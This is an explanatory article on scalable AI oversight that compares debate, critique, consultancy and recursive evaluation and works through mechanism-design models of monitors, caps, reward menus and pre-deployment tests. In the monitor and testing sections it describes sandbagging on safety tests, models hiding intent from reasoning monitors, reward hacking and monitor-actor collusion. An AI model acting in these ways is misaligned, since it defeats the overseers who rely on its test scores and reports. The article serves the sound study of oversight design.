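# When extra structure in AI oversight protocols pays off: debate, recursive evaluation and simpler alternatives

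## Simple and multi-stage ways to oversee an AI when the evaluator can be wrong

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that turns an AI system's output into a verdict, a permission or a reward. In the simplest protocol, a person looks at the output and says whether it is acceptable. More elaborate protocols add a second model that looks for faults, two models that argue in front of the person, or a chain of evaluators in which each checks the one before. Researchers call this area of study scalable oversight because they want supervision that keeps working when the AI knows more, or works faster, than its supervisor. An evaluator is any person or model whose assessment the protocol relies on, and the judge is the evaluator that gives the final verdict.

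*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the same oversight procedure. When the procedure is used to check a working system, the evaluator's verdict decides whether a single output goes ahead. When it is used for training, the verdict becomes a reward that changes what the system does from then on. In both uses, an extra stage requires more resources and usually adds another evaluator who can also be wrong.

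Code review is an everyday example of the difficulty. A programmer, or now often a model, submits a change to a company's software, and a colleague reads it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technical chief had set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an automated reviewer looked at rose from about 19% to about 84%. The rate at which the company later reversed changes did not rise, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

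That is one unusually keen company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that changes with traces of AI authorship get human review less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 47% said that at least half the time they encountered a change that was too large, and 27% said the same of subtly incorrect code. Developers who used AI to help with reviews reported no less trouble keeping up. One interviewee described a change that fixed the reported fault but broke the way nearly everyone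 views their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the change.

### One code change under five protocols

Suppose a model submits a change of that sort, several thousand lines long, to an email service, and the reviewer has an hour.

In direct evaluation, the simplest protocol, the reviewer sees the task and the change and gives a verdict. The reviewer gets nothing from the authoring model except its code. If the verdict is used in training, the model earns reward when the reviewer approves. Experiments often include a related baseline with a similar name. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) has the weak judge work out the answer alone, without seeing a stronger model's attempt. This measures how hard the task is for the judge, not how well the judge grades someone else's answer.

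In consultancy, one AI argues to the reviewer for one verdict, and in many versions the reviewer can question it. The reviewer then decides, and the consultant is rewarded if the reviewer sides with it. In the assigned form, the experimenter tells the consultant whether to argue for merging or rejecting, while in the open form the consultant chooses. Kenton and colleagues meant the assigned form to simulate a bad case of training on human feedback, in which the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They concede that it is a weak baseline, because half the time the reviewer hears only a case for the wrong answer.

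In a critique protocol, a second model comments once before the reviewer decides. The most useful comment here would be concrete, such as an input that makes the new code fail, which the reviewer can run in a minute. The critic may agree or disagree with the proposed answer, as in the protocols in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The critic's reward is a separate design choice. It may get no reward, a reward for being right when somebody knows the truth, or a reward for persuading the reviewer.

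But the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the critic's objection is sound. Somebody then has to look for flaws in the objection, and perhaps in the reply to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes turning this exchange into a game. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. For the email change, one AI, Alice, might say that it is safe to merge. The other, Bob, replies that the new code can show one user's mail to another on a shared device. Alice answers that the login routine clears the stored messages first. Bob points to the line where that routine can exit early, so the reviewer now has only that line to read.

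The full case for and against the change is a tree of every argument and every reply, which is far too large to review in an hour. A debate follows a single path down the tree, and if both sides choose their strongest replies, that path is evidence about the rest. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They have proofs for an idealised judge, but they treat whether the claim holds for human judges as an empirical question.

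Recursive evaluation splits the work into stages. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a version called iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. To decide whether a code change is safe to merge, for example, the person might ask which functions it alters and what else calls them, and eventually something like "Can this value be empty when line 212 runs?" The decomposition ends in leaf questions, which are small enough for the judge to answer directly. The paper gives the example of a hundred-page design document, which nobody has to read in full if the subquestions are suitable. The model learns to predict the answers that the person and the copies reach together, and the improved model then supplies the copies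 for the next round. No one wins or loses in this scheme, whereas in a debate the party that answers a subquestion has a stake in the main question.

Recursive reward modelling, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018), uses rewards to train a series of agents. The user first trains an agent on a task that the user can evaluate unaided. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a broader task, and the process repeats. For example, one agent might learn to summarise code changes and another to check test results, and both would help the user reward an agent that writes code. The paper compares this to a company in which every manager evaluates only their direct reports, with help from other teams. It leaves open whether a small mistake by a helper leads to a larger one in the agent being evaluated.

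### Five things a protocol can add

Protocol names only loosely describe what the protocols contain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "debate" for a protocol in which the critic speaks once and the author never replies. That sequence of speeches is a critique, but the rewards make the protocol a debate. If a fraction *r* of the judge's votes goes to the author, the author earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*. It therefore helps to break protocols down into the kinds of structure that a designer can add separately.

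A designer can add evaluators. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. In the 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues sample one judge model eight times and average its votes, so six votes for the author give the author 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Asking eight reviewers once each would be a different protocol, for reasons given in the next part.

A protocol can also add rounds. In a longer variant of the same training game, the author writes a rebuttal, and the judge votes after reading it. The rebuttal lets the author expose a false objection, but it also gives the author a second chance to persuade the judge.

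Giving participants opposed incentives changes their rewards but not the order in which they speak. A critic that gets the same reward whatever the judge decides has no particular reason to search hard for faults. If it gets a larger reward whenever the judge rejects the change, it has a reason to search for faults but also to invent them.

Deeper decomposition means more levels between the main question and the leaf questions, or a longer chain of evaluators who assist or check one another. Each level makes the individual judgements smaller but adds a point where somebody has to combine them correctly. Each level can also leave something out. For example, if no subquestion covers how people view their mail, the new agent can handle that part in any way.

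The last addition gives the supervisor more instruments. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper in economic theory, studies a monitor, the weaker system that supervises, and an actor, the stronger system that acts. With the smallest set of instruments, the monitor either approves, which leaves the actor free, or refuses, which imposes a fixed default. With a larger set, it can restrict the actor to a range of permitted actions. With the largest, it sets the reward for each action. In the email case, these powers would be accepting or refusing the change, confining the model to certain files, and deciding what the model gains from each kind of edit. The paper's benchmark is the first best, the outcome the human would get if the AI's aims and knowledge were fully known and under control.

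### Four ways an evaluator fails

Which addition helps depends on what is wrong with the evaluator. Random error is the mildest problem. A tired reviewer, for example, can miss a flaw they would have caught the day before, and more than half of the developers Newman and colleagues asked said that review drains them more than it used to. Adding evaluators helps with random error if their mistakes are independent. If three such reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time.

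A systematic error is a mistake that an evaluator makes consistently on a certain kind of case, so others can learn to exploit it. For example, a reviewer who trusts any change that passes its tests will approve every faulty change that passes them. Voting does not help if all the voters make the same error, as they almost certainly will if they are one model asked eight times. Elasky and colleagues list several biases that earlier work found in model judges, including preferences for answers in a certain position, for longer answers, and for text the judge itself wrote. In training, systematic errors are worse than random errors of the same size because the AI learns where they occur. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting errors in how reward is assigned, without doing the task.

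An evaluator can also judge accurately but have different aims. Some reviewers told Newman and colleagues about pressure to merge a set number of changes a week, and one said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A reviewer under such a target may pass a change they know is doubtful. Bergemann and colleagues represent this bias as the distance between what each party wants and what the human wants. The human wants the action to match the state of the world, θ, while the monitor wants it to be θ + *w* and the actor wants θ + *b*. Each party's loss is the square of the gap between the action and what it wanted. Better information lets a monitor with a large *w* steer more exactly towards its own target, so it does not correct the bias.

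The remaining failure is being too easily persuaded, so that the verdict depends more on the quality of the advocacy than on the facts. Elasky and colleagues distinguish between treating a critic's objection as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony to summarise. Only a judge who treats it as a claim runs the input that the critic says will fail. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that consultancy, in which the judge converses with an AI advocate, makes the problem worse because every question gives the advocate another chance to persuade. Judges can also be too hard to persuade. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. A judge with enough of this bias gains nothing from a debate, however honest the winning side. Belief bias is a systematic error, and a remedy that makes judges harder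 to persuade could easily make it worse.

### Equilibrium, dominant strategy and incentive compatibility

When participants earn rewards, the rules alone don't determine what they will do, so the literature uses three terms from game theory to analyze their behavior. To illustrate these terms, suppose two reviewers check changes, three in ten of which are flawed. Careful reading always reveals the flaw and takes a reviewer 1 unit of effort. The company pays each reviewer 10 whenever their verdicts agree.

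If both reviewers read and report what they find, each ends with 9. If one stops reading and approves everything, that reviewer agrees with the careful colleague only seven times in ten and gets 7 on average, so neither gains by stopping. A set of strategies from which no participant gains by departing alone is called an equilibrium. The scheme has a second equilibrium, in which both reviewers approve everything unread. They then always agree and each gets 10, which is more than they get by reading, and a reviewer who alone starts to read and report honestly drops to 6.

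Now suppose the company pays 10 for a verdict that matches what a later audit establishes. Careful reading is then the best choice whatever the colleague does, giving 9 against 7 for blind approval. Such a choice is called a dominant strategy. Predictions based on a dominant strategy are much more reliable, since nobody has to guess what anyone else expects. But the scheme needs an audit that finds the truth, and people usually want an elaborate protocol because they lack one.

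A scheme is incentive compatible when each participant does best by being honest and, if it also acts, by following the scheme's recommendation. The first payment rule makes honest review the best choice only if the colleague is honest too, while the second makes it the best choice whatever the colleague does. For AI systems, Bergemann and colleagues require honesty and obedience together, because a system might misreport what it is and then disobey the instruction it receives as a result. They assume that a capable model can fail a test it could have passed, but that a weak one cannot pass a test beyond its ability.

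Irving and colleagues similarly hope that in every equilibrium of their debate game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. None of this requires an AI to want things as a person does, since Bergemann and colleagues allow "preferences" to be shorthand for stable and coherent choices. The predictions become less reliable as a model's choices become less stable.

### When added structure pays off

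Extra structure is worth adding when a protocol gives better verdicts or better behaviour than the simplest alternative for the same compute and human time, or equally good results for less. The simplest alternative is often direct evaluation, but if a single critique does as well as a three-round debate, beating a plain verdict does not yet justify the debate's later rounds. In the format that Elasky and colleagues use, a full debate has two speakers in each of two rounds, which adds four speeches to the answer. The same compute might have produced several more votes, or one vote from a stronger judge. For the email change, an hour spent on a debate transcript should be compared with an hour spent on the code.

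One protocol can be better than another on some measures and worse on others. Accuracy, which is how often the verdict is right, can be badly misleading. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are mostly right on the questions that experimenters set, OpenTrust would score very well with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight.

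They propose to measure the effect on training separately, as the difference between the reward an AI gets for arguing for the true answer and the reward it gets for arguing for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the AI gains nothing by being truthful, even if the verdicts look accurate now.

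Oversight protocols take computing and the judge's time, and they add delay. No fixed rate converts one of these into another. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merging, a delay that the count of merged changes did not measure. A protocol used in training may also slow the training itself, since some of the effort goes into teaching the critic.

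Predictability is how narrowly the protocol's incentives fix what the AI will do. The example of reviewers paid for agreement shows that predictability can fail even when all the rules are known, since two equilibria fit the rules and the rules do not determine which one will occur. A learning system may also never settle into any equilibrium during training. Irving and colleagues describe how this could happen in debate. Agents learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest opponents for lack of practice, and then lose to the next dishonest opponent that appears. The judge's verdicts might look respectable when averaged over such a cycle, but the AI's behaviour would depend on when training stopped.

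## How much power to give a monitor that has its own bias

A company that can't check a strong model's work may give the job to a weaker model that it trusts more. It then has to decide how much power to give this monitor, which can use wide powers for its own ends. Bergemann and colleagues study this choice with mechanism design, the branch of economics about designing rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome. The examples in their preliminary paper are deliberately simplified, so the numbers illustrate how incentives interact and are not estimates for any real system.

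In their framework, a designer doesn't know what an AI wants, what it can do or how much it knows. The designer commits to a rule that sets the reward for each action based on a report from the AI. The AI makes its report, learns more about the situation and then acts. A report can be any behaviour that the designer observes before the AI acts, such as a test score or a record from a trial period. An AI can hide an ability but can't fake one, so a model might deliberately fail a security test, receive the loose permissions that the company gives to harmless systems, and then use the skill it had hidden.

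If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, selection will favour models that misbehave only when oversight is weak, even without any planning by the models.

What the designer can measure also limits what a rule can do. If the designer could measure both the AI's action and the true state of the world, it could reward the right action in every situation and reach the first best. Bergemann and colleagues' model of a weak monitor covers the harder case where rewards can depend on the action but only the actor knows what the situation calls for.

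### Three sets of powers

Suppose an actor model repairs faults in an email service. The extent of the repair a fault needs, θ, is equally likely to be any value from 0 (a one-line patch) to 1 (a full rewrite). The human wants a repair of θ, the actor wants θ + *b* and the monitor wants θ + *w*. Each one's loss is again the square of the gap between the actual repair and the one it wants. A positive *b* or *w* therefore means preferring a larger repair than the fault needs.

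First the human decides which powers the monitor gets. The monitor then sees *b*, perhaps by reading the actor's written reasoning, but it never sees θ. It chooses one of the instruments its powers allow. Finally, the actor sees θ and the chosen instrument, and acts.

With the smallest set of powers, approval lets the actor choose θ + *b*, which gives the human a loss of *b*². Refusal imposes a medium repair of 1/2 whatever the fault, which gives the human an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The human would therefore accept any actor with a bias smaller than about 0.289, because a somewhat biased expert is better than a fixed default. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of this point. An agent must be almost perfectly aligned before a human would be willing to delegate every possible decision to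 it, but a capable misaligned agent can still be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with less reach.

The monitor, however, decides by comparing its own losses, and approves if (*b* − *w*)² is no greater than 1/12 + *w*². A monitor biased towards large repairs is therefore more lenient towards an actor biased in the same direction.

With the second set of powers, the monitor chooses which actions to permit. If the actor wants larger repairs than the monitor does, the monitor caps them at 1 + 2*w* − *b*. If the actor wants smaller ones, the monitor sets a floor at 2*w* − *b*. If the two biases differ by 1/2 or more, the monitor permits only *w* + 1/2.

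With the third set, the monitor chooses the actor's reward for each action. Its best choice is a constant penalty of 2(*b* − *w*) per unit of repair, which becomes a bonus when *b* is below *w*. In every state, this moves the actor's preferred repair from θ + *b* to θ + *w*, which is exactly the repair the monitor prefers. The monitor doesn't need to learn θ, because the actor knows it and chooses the repair accordingly. Of the three sets, this one is closest to training in which a second model's criticism affects the reward, as in the debate game of Kenton and colleagues.

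Writing *d* for the size of the difference between *b* and *w*, the average losses are as follows.

| Monitor's powers | Monitor's loss | Human's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | the smaller of *d*² and 1/12 + *w*² | *b*² after approval, 1/12 after refusal |
| Choose permitted actions, *d* below 1/2 | *d*² − (4/3)*d*³ | monitor's loss + 2*w*(*b* − *w*)(1 − 2*d*) + *w*² |
| Choose permitted actions, *d* at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/12 + *w*² |
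| Choose the reward | 0 | *w*² |

Each set of powers contains the one before it, because approval is the same as permitting everything, and banning an action is the same as giving it an infinitely bad reward. A monitor with more powers can always do what it would do with fewer, so extra powers never make it worse off.

The human has no such guarantee. Finer instruments let the monitor bring the actor's behaviour closer to the monitor's own target, but they don't close the gap between that target and the human's. The harm is clearest when the actor has no bias. Left alone, such an actor does exactly what the human wants, but a biased monitor with wide powers will push its behaviour towards the monitor's target instead.

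### When each set of powers is best

Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the actor's bias is 0.3 with probability *p* and zero otherwise.

When the monitor can only approve or refuse, it loses 0.04 if it approves the biased actor and about 0.093 if it refuses, so it approves. It also approves the unbiased actor, so the human's expected loss is 0.09*p, the same as with no monitor. The human would slightly prefer to have the biased actor refused, for a loss of 0.083 instead of 0.09, and an unbiased monitor would refuse it. A monitor bias of just over 0.011 is enough to make the monitor approve it instead.

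With permission sets, the monitor caps the biased actor at 0.9, whereas the human would have capped it at 0.7. The human's loss from that actor is therefore 0.063 instead of 0.054. The unbiased actor, which needed no limits, gets a floor of 0.2, so faults that need only a tiny patch receive a larger repair. The human's loss from this actor is about 0.0027. The expected loss over both kinds of actor is about 0.0027 + 0.0607*p.

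Under reward design, the human loses 0.01 whichever actor is present. Approval is therefore best when *p* is below 1/11 (about 0.091), permission sets are best between 1/11 and 11/91 (about 0.121), and reward design is best above 11/91. A slightly biased monitor's intervention is worth more when the actor is more likely to be biased.

If *p* stays at 0.05 and the monitor's bias varies instead, the order reverses. Reward design is best for a bias up to about 0.058, permission sets are best from there to about 0.083, and simple approval is best beyond that.

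None of these arrangements lets the human set a limit on the actor without using the monitor. Elsewhere in the paper, Bergemann and colleagues derive the best such limit for an actor whose bias is unknown but not negative. As long as no possible bias exceeds it, the best limit is a cap at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, which here is 1 − 0.3√*p*. The last column shows the human's expected loss under this cap, calculated from their formula.

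| Chance that the actor is biased | Approve or refuse | Permission sets | Reward design | Fixed cap, no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0066 |
| 0.20 | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 | 0.0128 |

The fixed cap beats approval and monitor-chosen permission sets at every value of *p* above zero, and reward design beats the cap only when *p* exceeds about 0.154. So in this example, permission sets are no longer best in any range of *p* once the human can set a cap without the monitor. Although the monitor knows the actor's exact bias and the human knows only the odds, the monitor's own bias outweighs that advantage.

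The cap relies on the human knowing the direction of the actor's bias. If the bias could go either way, a cap alone would guard against only one direction. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permission sets that the actor chooses from by reporting its bias.

### Restricting the rewards a monitor can choose

Letting the monitor design rewards hurts the human because the monitor can aim at its own target. Bergemann and colleagues prevent this by restricting which reward schedules the monitor may use.

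In the two-actor example, it is enough to let the monitor choose between no adjustment and a charge of 0.6 per unit of repair, which exactly cancels a bias of 0.3. With the biased actor, the charge leads to a repair of θ and a loss of 0.01 for the monitor, while no adjustment leads to θ + 0.3 and a loss of 0.04, so the monitor picks the charge. With the unbiased actor, no adjustment leads to θ and the charge leads to θ − 0.3, so the monitor picks no adjustment. The human gets θ both times and loses nothing. The monitor's loss would be lowest at θ + 0.1, but the menu doesn't include that repair.

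If the actor's bias can take any value in a range, the menu needs a schedule for each value, and the monitor can again aim at its own target. If the bias is 0.3, for example, the monitor could select the schedule for 0.2, leave 0.1 uncorrected and get θ + 0.1. The paper's construction prevents this by adding two extreme actions to every schedule, one far above 1 and the other equally far below 0, and forbidding all other actions outside the normal range. It sets the rewards for the extreme actions so that the actor takes the upper one only if its preferred repair, after the correction, is above 1.

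After an honest choice of schedule, the actor's preferred repair is θ, which is never above 1, so the actor never takes the extreme action. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the preferred repair becomes θ + 0.1, and the actor takes the extreme action whenever θ is above 0.9. With the upper extreme at 1.8, as in the paper's illustration, the lie gives the monitor its own preferred repair nine times in ten and the extreme action the tenth time, which raises its average loss from 0.01 to about 0.056. The lower extreme deters overstatement in the same way.

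The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias. If that limit is *W*, the upper extreme must be above 1 + *W* + √(*W*² + 2*W*), or about 1.56 when *W* is 0.1. A monitor gains little from a small lie, while the loss from an extreme action grows with the square of its distance, so a distant enough extreme deters every monitor whose bias is within the limit. Honesty is then the monitor's uniquely best choice, and the human gets the first-best outcome.

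The proof assumes that the monitor sees the actor's bias exactly, and small errors greatly increase the human's loss. If the monitor misreads the bias by 0.05 and acts on that reading, the actor takes an extreme action in one case in twenty. The human's average loss is then about 0.036, more than three times the 0.01 from unrestricted reward design with an accurate monitor. A misreading of about 0.015 eliminates the whole gain. Errors do less harm under the two-schedule menu because it contains no extreme actions. Even so, when *p* is 0.1, the monitor must identify the actor correctly about 93% of the time for the menu to match the fixed cap.

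It may also be hard to keep readings accurate. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intent while it keeps exploiting the task. In their analysis, they assume that the monitor sees the bias without effort and has no reason to avoid looking. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, studies the case where observation is private and takes effort. He proposes a contract that makes the monitor answerable for its monitoring, and shows exactly when such a contract can give it the right incentives. A designer using the restricted menu with a monitor that has to work for its information would also need something similar.

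The construction also assumes that the designer can set rewards freely, which includes attaching an exact reward to each action, making some actions impossible and offering a precisely judged temptation to do something terrible. Near the edge of the normal range, that temptation has to be almost irresistible. When θ is 0.99 and the monitor has been honest, the actor's own payoff is only about 0.016 higher for the right repair than for the extreme one, while choosing the extreme one would lower the human's payoff by about 0.66. An actor that optimises slightly badly could make that mistake often enough to ruin the scheme. Few companies would want to offer a coding model a reward for destroying the mail server, even if in theory the model would never do it.

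Collusion is another threat, because the monitor could understate the bias without penalty if the actor could promise to leave the extreme actions alone. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain of guardians who watch one another, have no ethical motives and can strike deals with their neighbours to avoid punishment. It finds that monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unbounded, which practically rules out monitoring by human guardians. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for an AI can be free and unbounded, an assumption they also use for schemes in which AIs score one another's reports. But a reward in training is only a number, and it is an open question whether a model's behaviour keeps responding as the number grows.

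### When a test before deployment is worth adding

A designer can also add a stage that tests an AI before it receives any permissions. Bergemann and colleagues show that the test's value depends on how the AI's bias varies with its capability. In their model, an AI with capability *c* can take any action up to *c*, where *c* is at most 1. The designer tests the AI and caps its actions based on the score. The designer doesn't observe the bias but knows how it varies with capability.

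Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, and in this model an AI benefits from it whenever a lower score brings a looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did this after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A set of caps prevents sandbagging only if a higher score never leads to a tighter cap. If the designer knew everything, the best cap for each AI would be 1 − *b*, or *c* if that is lower. These ideal caps meet the condition only if they never fall as capability rises.

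In one of the paper's illustrations, more capable systems are more biased, with *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1. The ideal cap is 0.78 for a system with a capability of 0.8 and 0.70 for the strongest system. The strongest system would then deliberately fail enough test questions to pass for the weaker one and get the looser cap. Because the designer can't enforce the ideal caps, the best remaining policy is a single cap for every system, which doesn't require the test. If capabilities are evenly spread between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75.

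If more capable systems are less biased, with *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*, the ideal caps are 0.80 for the weaker system and 0.90 for the strongest. No system gains by scoring lower, and a weak, biased system that would do better under the looser cap can't pass the test for it. The designer therefore does as well as if it already knew every system's capability and bias.

The test works as well as any test could here, but the benefit can be small. With the same even spread of capabilities, the best single cap without a test is about 0.87. Replacing that cap with the ideal ones reduces the human's loss by less than 0.0001 for any system, while the loss is still about 0.0087 even with the strongest and least biased system. The gain would be larger if bias fell sharply among the most capable systems. When bias is greatest at intermediate capability, the best policy combines a shared cap for intermediate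 systems with a looser cap for systems that prove they are highly capable.

So before running the test, a designer has to know whether more capable systems are more or less biased, which is close to what the test was supposed to help determine. The designer must also be able to commit in advance to how they will respond to each score. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, find that without commitment, testing can help only if the AI has imperfect recall, meaning it doesn't fully remember what it has already encountered.

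### Limiting discretion without knowing the AI's aims

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, ask what a designer can do without a monitor that can see the AI's bias or any idea how bias varies with capability. They assume the AI is either aligned and does the best it can for the designer, or hostile and does the worst it can. An earlier version (2025) contrasts their approach with the testing approach of Chen and colleagues. With enough tests and an AI that has imperfect recall, testing achieves the first best, because a hostile AI either eventually reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. Fudenberg and Liang instead limit the damage a hostile AI could do if nobody ever detected it.

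The example is a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Helping a patient counts as +1, harming one as −1, and leaving a patient untreated as 0. The designer knows the share of each group that would benefit and lets the AI choose whom to treat. The designer can limit the AI in two ways, by fixing how many patients in each group receive the treatment and by restricting the information the AI uses to choose them.

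Suppose 80 of 180 patients would benefit from treatment, and an AI with unrestricted information must treat 80. An aligned AI picks the 80 who would benefit and scores +80, while a hostile AI picks 80 who would be harmed and scores −80. Reducing the quota to 40 changes the scores to +40 and −40. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted information, a quota can reduce the worst-case loss only by reducing the best-case gain by the same amount.

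Restricting information does improve them. Suppose the designer allows data that can identify patients certain to benefit, but no data that could single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. With a quota of 30, an aligned AI still scores +30. The worst a hostile AI can do is treat 10 patients who benefit and 20 who don't, which scores −10. If the designer weights the worst case 5/8 and the best case 3/8, this arrangement is worth +5, compared with −20 for unrestricted information with a quota of 80 and zero for not using the AI.

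In groups that are unlikely to benefit, the best restriction lets the AI identify who will be helped but limits how well it can identify who will be harmed. In groups that are likely to benefit, the best restriction does the reverse. A cautious designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the chance of benefit is close to one half. In a group where only one patient in ten benefits, no restriction can stop a hostile AI from finding patients whose chance of benefit is 10% or less.

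Asking the AI for advice is no safer than letting it choose under a quota. Fudenberg and Liang consider a designer who asks the AI to forecast a probability for each kind of patient and treats everyone whose forecast is at least one half. The designer never does better than with a quota and can do worse, because a hostile AI then influences how many patients are treated as well as which ones.

For the email service, a quota might limit how many of the model's changes go live without review, but by itself that would reduce the benefit and the possible damage together. Limiting what the model can see might improve the ratio of benefit to damage, if the company can find information that helps the model make good repairs without showing it where a bad one would do the most harm. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can obtain information with any such limits, and leave open which limits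 real data could meet. They also leave out AIs that are only partly aligned.

Bergemann and colleagues model partial misalignment. An actor that always wants repairs 0.3 too large is still useful, and treating it as hostile would waste most of its value. But the fixed cap that did so well against that actor limits actions only from above, which is safe because the actor in the model never wants a repair that is much too small. A hostile system could choose the lowest action available, and the cap would not stop it.

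## When rival AIs inform a judge better than one

A designer can have two AIs argue opposing sides before a judge instead of relying on one monitor with its own bias. Economists have studied the same idea in courts, lobbying and legislatures, where the people who know the facts usually have a stake in the decision. The argument for opposed advocates assumes that they want different decisions, that each can obtain the evidence that helps its side, that the judge can verify what they present, and that the judge knows enough to draw the right conclusion when an advocate presents nothing.

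### What silence tells the judge

Suppose a model has run five tests on its change to the email service and wants approval. It can show or withhold any result, but it can't fake one. If the reviewer knows there were five tests and treats every missing result as a failure, the model does best by showing every pass. The reviewer then learns all five results from a single interested party. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition may be unnecessary, provided the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences.

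A reviewer who doesn't know how many tests the model ran may see three passing tests and never learn that two others failed. Adding a second model doesn't necessarily help, because one that is also rewarded for approval would hide the same failures. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is generally not enough to inform an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but can make up for those weaknesses if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A critic that is rewarded for rejection and has the same test results will show the reviewer the two failures, so the reviewer no longer has to infer them from what the first model left out.

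An advocate's silence is harder to interpret when the advocate may have found nothing. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when neither party proves anything.

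Suppose, for example, that half of all changes are flawed. A critic finds proof of a flaw in 80% of the flawed changes, and the author finds proof of soundness in 30% of the sound ones. If neither presents proof, the change has about a 78% chance of being sound, so the reviewer should approve it. The reviewer is then wrong only when the critic misses a flaw, which happens in 10% of all cases. A reviewer who instead investigates alone might find the truth 55% of the time, the average of 80% and 30%. That reviewer has to guess in the other 45% of cases and gets half of them wrong, for an error rate of 22.5%.

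If both advocates found proof 55% of the time, the error rate would again be 22.5%, so the whole gain in this example comes from uneven information. Shin (1996), an earlier version of the paper, similarly traces the advantage to increasing returns from improving one party's information. To benefit, the reviewer has to know which party is better informed. A reviewer who rejected every change without proof of soundness would be wrong in 35% of cases, much more often than one who investigated alone. The right rule also depends on the critic's ability. If the critic found only 20% of flaws, silence from both sides would be a reason to reject.

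### Giving advocates a reason to search

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why one neutral investigator may not search as hard as two partisans. Suppose the company can search for evidence that a change is urgent and for evidence that it is dangerous. It merges the change today if it finds only evidence of urgency, rejects it if it finds only evidence of danger, and otherwise waits for the next scheduled release. Each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, and the company can base rewards only on the decision that follows.

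The company waits when a single investigator finds both kinds of evidence, just as it does when the investigator finds neither. If it pays the investigator for any decision other than waiting, one search gives a 40% chance of payment and two searches give 48%. The payment must be at least 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile, for an expected cost of 6. Two advocates, each paid only when their own side wins, each have a 24% chance of payment, so about 4.17 is enough for each and the expected total cost is 2. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no payment of this kind can make the single investigator do both searches.

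For an AI in training, rewards may cost nothing, so saving on them matters little. It matters more that a neutral investigator sometimes cannot be motivated by any reward based on the final decision. This argument doesn't apply if the company can reward each piece of evidence directly, as it might when a critic submits an input that makes the code fail.

Partisans also select what they show. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model a court whose estimate depends on the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence. They compare it with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. When evidence is costly, neither system is always better.

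### Which arguments to hear when time is short

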